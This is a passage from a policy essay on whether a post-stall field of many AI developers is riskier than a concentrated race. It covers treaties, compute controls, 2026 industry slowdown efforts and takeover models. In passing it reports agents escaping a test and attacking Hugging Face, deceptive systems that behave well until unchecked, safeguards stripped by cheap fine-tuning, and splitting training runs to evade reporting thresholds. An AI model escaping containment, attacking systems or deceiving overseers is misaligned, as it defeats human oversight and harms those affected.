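Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to halt, a developer elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates are based on today's gaps. After a long stall, several other countries might already have caught up, and a halt by the United States and China would then gain no time.

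The treaty would create a coalition that starts with those two and draws in the rest. Members would get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips, then sanctions, and eventually, possibly, other measures to disrupt their projects. In the cartel model, inspections shorten the round and sanctions reduce the profit from cheating, so a larger group could hold together. The coalition would still have to be willing to punish every country that could break out, and a stall would increase the number of countries that could.

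A government could also break out of the treaty quickly. The treaty leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's models, so a government could expel the inspectors and start training at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and the factories might extend this delay to a decade or more, but they judged the cost too high. They also expect the task to get harder each year governments wait, as chips spread and governments build secret facilities. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they say the political will does not exist.

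Powers to track chips and researchers could also serve an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than such monitoring would, possibly in the hands of fewer than ten people. That is a good answer if a few companies lead, but it is weaker if many developers are close together, because no single group is as likely to end up in sole control and governments would have to watch many more people.

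### Training spread over many sites

Chip inspectors look for large clusters, but developers are learning to train models without them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two practices that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company runs a single training job across several of its own data centres, usually because no one site has enough electricity. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way. In decentralised training, many participants contribute chips over the internet, ideally with nobody in charge.

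Both rely on data parallelism. Each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites periodically combine what their copies have learned. This used to require extremely fast connections. Newer methods cut the traffic between copies, often by a factor of 500, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough. Participants on different continents trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, and had to synchronise only once every 38 minutes.

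A developer could use these methods to avoid a compute threshold by splitting one run among several cloud providers, none of which would see enough computation to report it. Providers might detect this if they shared information about how much data each customer's machines exchange and with whom, but a developer could disguise the pattern by varying the timing.

A fully decentralised training network would be even harder to control. Participants could join without permission, and the network would reorganise itself whenever some left, so no authority could shut it down by acting against one company or building. No training network was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote, though some start-ups were aiming to build one.

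The present danger is smaller than this suggests. The decentralised models performed worse than others of the same size, and INTELLECT-1 is tiny next to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Spreading the work over many sites also does not reduce it, so a run that needs 26,000 chips in one place needs at least as many in total across fifty. Decentralised training becomes a serious way round the rules only when better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed to what volunteers or a few small data centres can provide.

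### Many developers, few chip factories

The best reason to think rules could hold with many developers is that governments may not need to supervise each one. Nearly all developers use chips from the same few factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Five American companies own most of the computing power sold so far. A government that could require those five to check their customers would indirectly reach most developers, however many there were.

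Kryś and colleagues, who study decentralised AI projects, expect the largest cloud companies to adopt any useful method those projects invent, and to stay ahead because they can afford more of the best chips. They conclude that export controls and other policies aimed at computing power will matter for the foreseeable future.

This argument is convincing for training runs that need thousands of chips and for anyone who wants to run millions of copies of a model, but less so for matching a frontier that stopped years ago. In the table, matching it after four and a half years takes 260 H100s, about one in 80,000 of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Controls on new sales don't affect chips that people already own. If a crash had spread second-hand chips among many new owners, inspectors would have even more owners to find.

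The concentration of chip making therefore gives governments a few years of control over who can match a stalled frontier, or much longer if algorithms stop improving too. Once the stall ended, that concentration would matter again if the new method needed enormous training runs, but much less if it needed little compute.

### What the leading companies managed in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. A week later, employees of the fairly small group of companies leading AI development published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not call for a pause.

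More than 1,200 employees signed, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, publicly opposed a slowdown even though his chief scientist had signed, as the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reported.

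The leaders went further in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but developers would take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

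Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably on the same day. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, so a slowdown that preserved the existing order would benefit it.

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that customers get less for their money when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would if they were competing (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026), but they object to the companies deciding to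 do so together.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering some safety discussions. Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for a waiver. Antitrust law is meant to prevent the kind of agreement the cartel model describes, and it has no general exception for agreements with a good purpose. Companies that want a dependable limit on their pace probably need a government to permit or impose it.

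Trump rejected calls for AI regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the country could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

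### Talks between the United States and China

Bessent's objection is strong against an American pause with no Chinese commitment, because the best Chinese companies are so close to their American rivals, but it is weaker against trying to get a commitment. China's first response was discouraging. It called the American campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's September article *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

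Yet the U.S. and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue that month, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. The two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety.

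The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. The United States had tightened its controls on advanced chips just before the meeting, so the two governments were competing and negotiating at the same time. A channel for reporting incidents could help each side learn sooner of trouble on the other, but it would not limit what either side builds.

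That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible American law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and regulate the pace of frontier development as a whole. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators and taken some further steps on its own.

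In about four months, the companies produced a joint diagnosis, some outside scrutiny and a voluntary accord, but no binding limit on the pace of development. Antitrust law, the White House's opposition and distrust of China were all obstacles. None of these came from having too many developers, so a small group is evidently not enough to secure such a limit.

Much of what they did achieve would be harder with many more companies. Four chief executives could answer one another within a day, and the leaders of six companies could attend the same meeting. A few specialist organisations can place evaluators inside four companies, but fifty would need a large inspectorate, and many of the fifty might be in countries that refused to admit it. If companies value profit a year away 10% less than profit today, then in the cartel model four companies can keep an agreement as long as they discover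 any breach within 2.7 years, while fifty would have to discover it within ten weeks.

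## Is a crowded field after a stall more dangerous than a concentrated race?

A stall would leave more developers able to use the next dangerous advance, but it would also give the world more time to prepare. Fifty companies after a stall might have a decade of safety research to draw on, while four companies racing to the same advance today might have only months. The crowded field would be more dangerous if the extra developers added more risk than the extra time removed.

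### More time against more developers

People on AI safety forums have argued since at least 2019 about whether waiting makes it easier or harder for developers to agree not to build a dangerous system. Falling computing costs should make it harder, because more groups become able to build one and it becomes less obvious who they are. In 2019, someone who expected AGI within a year could reasonably guess that DeepMind would build it. Waiting could also make agreement easier, because more people may come to accept that a badly designed system would harm everyone, including its makers. Governments may get better at monitoring developers, and a company with better security can hold back without fearing that a rival will steal its work.

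Both kinds of change have happened since then. DeepMind now has many rivals, and the heads of several leading companies warn about the danger in public. But a stall could undo some of that awareness. If the predicted breakthroughs failed to arrive, many people might decide the warnings had been hype, and money for safety research might disappear along with other AI funding.

A common position is that slower AI progress is good but having more laboratories with smaller leads is bad. People who hold it want to slow all developers at once, and they worry about measures that slow only the most careful ones. They also think a year of safety research is worth most when researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, so a stall would help most if the method that ended it resembled today's.

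In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI thought the safest course was to reach AGI fairly soon and go through the transition slowly, because coordination seemed easier on a short timeline and there would be less unused computing power to drive a sudden jump. The concern about unused computing power applies strongly to a stall, since the world's stock of chips could grow about elevenfold in five years even with flat spending. But having few developers helps only if they reach an agreement, and in 2026 the leading companies agreed on no binding limit.

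Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. The 2035 world is the closest to a stall, because it may include a brief "AI winter" after current methods reach their limits. In a rough estimate, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, and 55–90% more than in the 2045 world. The future is worth less in the 2027 world mainly because a few people are more likely to seize extreme power, and in the 2045 world mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence.

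Forethought also expects a takeover to be less likely at later dates, so 2035 beats 2027 on both counts. Waiting until 2045 is harder to justify. If the chance of avoiding a takeover in 2035 were already above 65%, even perfect safety in 2045 would not make up for the lower value of the future. People who worry less about authoritarian influence would put the best date later.

These estimates are too favourable to a stall in one respect. They assume that a late transition will probably also be slow, because whatever makes AI hard to improve both delays the transition and slows it once it starts. But if a stall ended with a new method that needed little compute and a large stock of idle chips, the transition could be late and still be fast. The new method might also be harder to make safe. Today's models learn detailed knowledge of human values from human writing, and Forethought notes that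 a system trained from scratch to win at strategy games would lack that knowledge.

Waiting also carries risk, because other dangers continue in the meantime. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Assuming safe superintelligence would remove that risk, another year of delay is worthwhile for civilisation if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. For people alive now, who each face a yearly risk of death of about 0.75%, the reduction would have to be closer to one percentage point.

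During a stall, the spread of existing AI models could raise the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe, for example by helping more people make biological weapons. If that risk rose to 0.5%, each year of delay would have to lower the risk from future AI by more than half a percentage point to reduce the overall risk. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily lower the risk from future AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year for some years, but perhaps not for decades.

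### The diffusion lag as time for defence

The delay between a leader's first use of a dangerous capability and its wider spread gives defenders time to prepare. Different writers call this delay a "critical period", a "governance window" or an "adaptation buffer". If defenders need nine months to prepare and attackers get the capability six months after the leader, people are exposed for three months. That rises to eight months if attackers get it after one month.

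A stall would make old capabilities less dangerous, because defenders would have years to prepare for anything that models could already do when the frontier stopped. But it would make new capabilities more dangerous, because a new method that spread within weeks would give defenders almost no warning.

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a letter urging organisations to use what they called the "defenders' window". According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the signatories expected attacks to become more frequent and more complicated in the following months. They also thought AI could already help defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years.

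Once attackers have models as good as the defenders', they have an advantage that is easy to underestimate. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. The attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. The chance of finding one is

*1 − (1 − p(1 − p))<sup>100</sup>*

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker finds one the defender missed |
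|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 1.0% |

Better models on both sides at first make the attacker more likely to succeed. The defender becomes safe only when it finds nearly everything.

A long stall gives defenders their best chance to fix most of the flaws that attackers could find. While frontier models are improving, each new one finds flaws that earlier ones missed, so defenders always have more to fix. Once progress stalls, the only additional flaws that models can find in a given program are those that take more computing power to find. Two copies of the same model also tend to find the same flaws, so a defender that runs the attacker's model first can fix most of what the attacker would have found.

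This works for software whose owners install updates. Programmers also keep writing new code with new flaws, and some dangers have no equivalent of a patch. Preparing for an engineered virus means building vaccine factories and screening DNA orders, which takes years and requires government funding.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had been testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government, consulted it about what to disclose, restricted access to the findings, and kept their methods secret. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

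Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details was much less risky.

The December case shows how a lead can help defenders. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to move faster to the new standards. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cyber agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid. The agency didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Defenders were also lucky with the timing. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green,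 who thought there could hardly have been a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because organisations were already replacing their old ones.

The leaders' head start may give only some defenders enough time to move to the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems by the middle of 2027. They may finish before the best followers catch up, since those followers are three to ten months behind the leaders' public models and further behind unreleased ones. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. If the frontier had stopped in December 2026, followers with a tenth of the leaders' budget would have caught up by about August 2028, at the rates in the worked example. Around 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, but the slowest organisations would still have been exposed for more than two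 years.

If fifty developers had been at the same level, one of them might well have leaked or exploited the weaknesses before defenders were ready. But the two companies made their discoveries separately, both within recent months, so even in a concentrated field, other developers may soon be able to make the same discovery as the first.

The case also shows why some people distrust concentration. For a time, two companies and one government knew of a weakness in systems that the whole world uses. The British learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. The NSA protects American networks but also collects foreign intelligence, and an agency in that position could have quietly exploited the weakness.

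### The dangers of concentration

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks it would be terrible for a few chief executives or one president to control the most capable AI. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which a president can't easily use to become a dictator. Superintelligent AI could help in a domestic power struggle as well as in a war. A ruler today needs the cooperation of officials and soldiers, but sufficiently capable AI could replace many of them.

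A concentrated field also has fewer ways to catch a mistake. Kokotajlo worries about failures that stay hidden until it is too late, because a capable system with the wrong goals might behave well until it no longer had to. If only one advanced system existed, nobody could check it against an independent system of equal ability. Several developers with different methods could check one another's work, although systems built in the same way might all have the same fault.

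Outsiders could check more if companies shared their research. The forum post *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a world where everyone can see what any AI researcher sees and run the same experiments, and argues that rules would then be far simpler to decide on and enforce. A company with a large lead has a commercial reason to refuse to share its research. A stall might weaken that reason, since companies have less to hide once they have all reached the same level.

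Attempts to slow AI down can concentrate power. Carlsmith points out that a national regulator can approve a company's AI without building AI itself, just as an aviation authority certifies aircraft. Rival countries have no such neutral authority over them. If the United States had to show an international body that its next system was safe, it would fear that its secrets would reach China through the inspectors. Governments might avoid this problem by merging their projects, or one country might use military superiority to impose its rules. Either course would put enormous power in few hands.

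The case for open-weight models includes a different objection to concentration. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored software. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the chips that advanced AI needs. For most of the rest, downloading a model is the main way to have their own. Keeping weights secret also leaves some dangers in place. Researchers removed the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model for less than $0.20, using ten training examples and the company's own customisation service.

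There is good evidence that people evade restrictions. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. This doesn't show that restrictions increase total harm, because secret use of a weak model may be less dangerous than open use of a strong one. Gomes proposes building safeguards into chips, so that people could share models widely while authorities checked how those models were run. But existing chips lack these safeguards, and after a long stall those chips might be enough to train a dangerous model.

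*Pause at least after unipolarity*, another forum post, takes the opposite side, advocating a pause that might last for centuries. Its author thinks only something like a worldwide monopoly on force could sustain it, and hopes that a peaceful coalition will establish one. Such a coalition would eliminate the problem of a crowded field, but the outcome would then depend on whoever controlled the coalition.

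### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario behind Plan A, aims to get the benefits of a slowdown without concentrating power. Plan A is a proposed US-Chinese pause in AI development at the level of top human experts. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

Kokotajlo described four principles to Rodriguez and Cox.

- Buy time by preventing AI from improving itself at runaway speed.
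- Make AI research completely transparent. Companies would publish how they train their models, although Axios' *First look* reports that they would keep the weights private.
- Spread AI widely, and let other companies and countries catch up with the frontier. The first two principles should bring this about.
- Keep the progress reversible. If the agreement collapsed, its members would destroy the data centres built since it began. Otherwise a new race could start with 10 to 100 times more computing power than the old one.

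Plan A therefore creates a crowded field on purpose. Its safety depends mainly on keeping the expert-level systems inside guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything they did. Each member country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the other members were doing.

The planners still don't want the pause to last too long. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, gives three main reasons. International agreements tend to break down. A government that hid some of its chips could eventually build dangerous AI in secret. And better chips and algorithms could one day let people train such AI on equipment any university might own, so countries could no longer trust that nobody was cheating.

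Estimates differ on how long a pause could last before a secret project using the hidden chips became a threat. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Carlsmith calculates that, at the past rate of algorithmic progress, a project with 1% of a paused leader's compute would match the leader in about four and a half years. At that rate, a project with 1.5% would need about four years. Matching a paused leader is easier than gaining a decisive advantage over it, and algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause. Even so, Carlsmith is confident only that such an agreement could hold for a few years, perhaps somewhat longer.

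Some critics think Plan A gives too little weight to the chance that a small laboratory will find a method that needs few chips. Others object to the surveillance it requires. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* replies that governments and companies would find it harder to abuse AI if more of them had it and the public could see how they trained it. Kokotajlo recommends Plan A because he thinks every alternative is worse, but he gives it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening and expects about a 15% risk of total catastrophe if it does.

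An unplanned stall would produce many developers with similar capabilities, but without Plan A's inspectors, guarded data centres or promise to destroy new data centres. The hopeful view of a crowded field in Plan A is therefore weak evidence that a stall would be safe.

### The Polarity Problem

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligent system or several would shape the future, and which would be better for people. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning its values fit humanity's. If a single system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many systems survive, about 10% of them will be aligned, and people may survive as part of a coalition, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many systems.

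The systems might instead fight one another for a long time and harm humanity in the process. The thought experiment also depends on the systems succeeding or failing independently. If every developer used the same method, either nearly all the systems would be aligned or nearly none would, so a thousand might be little better than one.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model whether the first system could eliminate its rivals. It needs an attack time *A* to plan and carry out an attack. The second system appears after a lag *L* and needs a defence time *D* to protect itself. The first system ends up alone if

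*A < L + D*

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3. The first system wins if its lead is longer than 27 days, so it would win with a three-month lead but not with a two-week one. A stall would shrink leads, making it more likely that several systems survive.

But if defending takes longer than attacking, the first system wins however small its lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this is quite likely in hacking, at least when neither side has invested much, because the defender has to find the same flaws as the attacker. A crowded field could then still end with one system in control. The stall would only have widened the range of developers that might build it, and the first to finish might be one of the least careful.

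### When one bad system is enough

The 10% thought experiment supports having many systems because a minority of good ones can protect people. If one bad system could destroy everyone, the same assumptions would favour having only one system. The table compares three possibilities, assuming that each developer's system has the same, independent probability of being safe.

| Chance that each system is safe | Number of systems | Good outcome if all must be safe | If a majority must be safe | If one safe system is enough |
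|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 5 | 59% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 50 | 0.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 10% | 50 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 99.5% |

Every system must be safe when a single release can do irreversible harm, for example by helping someone make a contagious virus. When systems influence the world through trade, politics or bargaining, it matters more whether most of them are safe, so a larger field helps if most developers are careful and hurts otherwise. One good system may be enough when its developer can share a solution with everyone, such as a patch for widely used software.

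The same discovery can fall under more than one of these rules. One honest developer was enough to warn the world about the weaknesses in cryptography, but a dishonest one could have exploited them without anyone's help. The outcome depended on whether the warning came early enough for people to act.

If every system must be safe, a concentrated race is also dangerous, because several developers are hurrying. Suppose four companies race and each has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none does is 41%. Twenty developers after a stall would have the same chance of avoiding catastrophe if each had a 4.4% risk. Each developer's risk must therefore fall to about a fifth of its earlier level to offset a fivefold rise in their number.

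Safety research could plausibly offset a fivefold rise in risk. In Gan's model, a year of research at the normal rate cuts the later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been, so 19 months would be enough. If a year of research cut the risk by only 10%, it would take 15 years. Both figures assume that the research continues through the stall, that it applies to the new method, and that every developer uses it. Most of the race models suggest, however, that competition would tempt more developers to cut corners. If one of the twenty developers ignored the research and kept a risk of 20%, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would fall from 41% to 34%.

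### When each side is right

The crowded field is safer if the stall lasts long enough for defenders to prepare and for safety research to make real progress, and if that research still applies when the stall ends. A new method that needed enormous training runs would also help, because few developers could use it at first. The argument for having many developers is strongest if the main danger is that someone will use AI to seize power, but it holds only if defences work quickly enough for several developers to survive.

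The concentrated race is safer if one careless release can do irreparable harm and the method that ends the stall is cheap, sudden and unlike today's AI. Years of research on language models might then be of little use, and dozens of developers could have the new capability before anyone had built a defence. But the concentrated race is safer only if its leaders use their advantage to warn others and slow down. If they raced one another instead, the world would get little benefit from having few developers and would also miss the extra years of research that a stall would allow.
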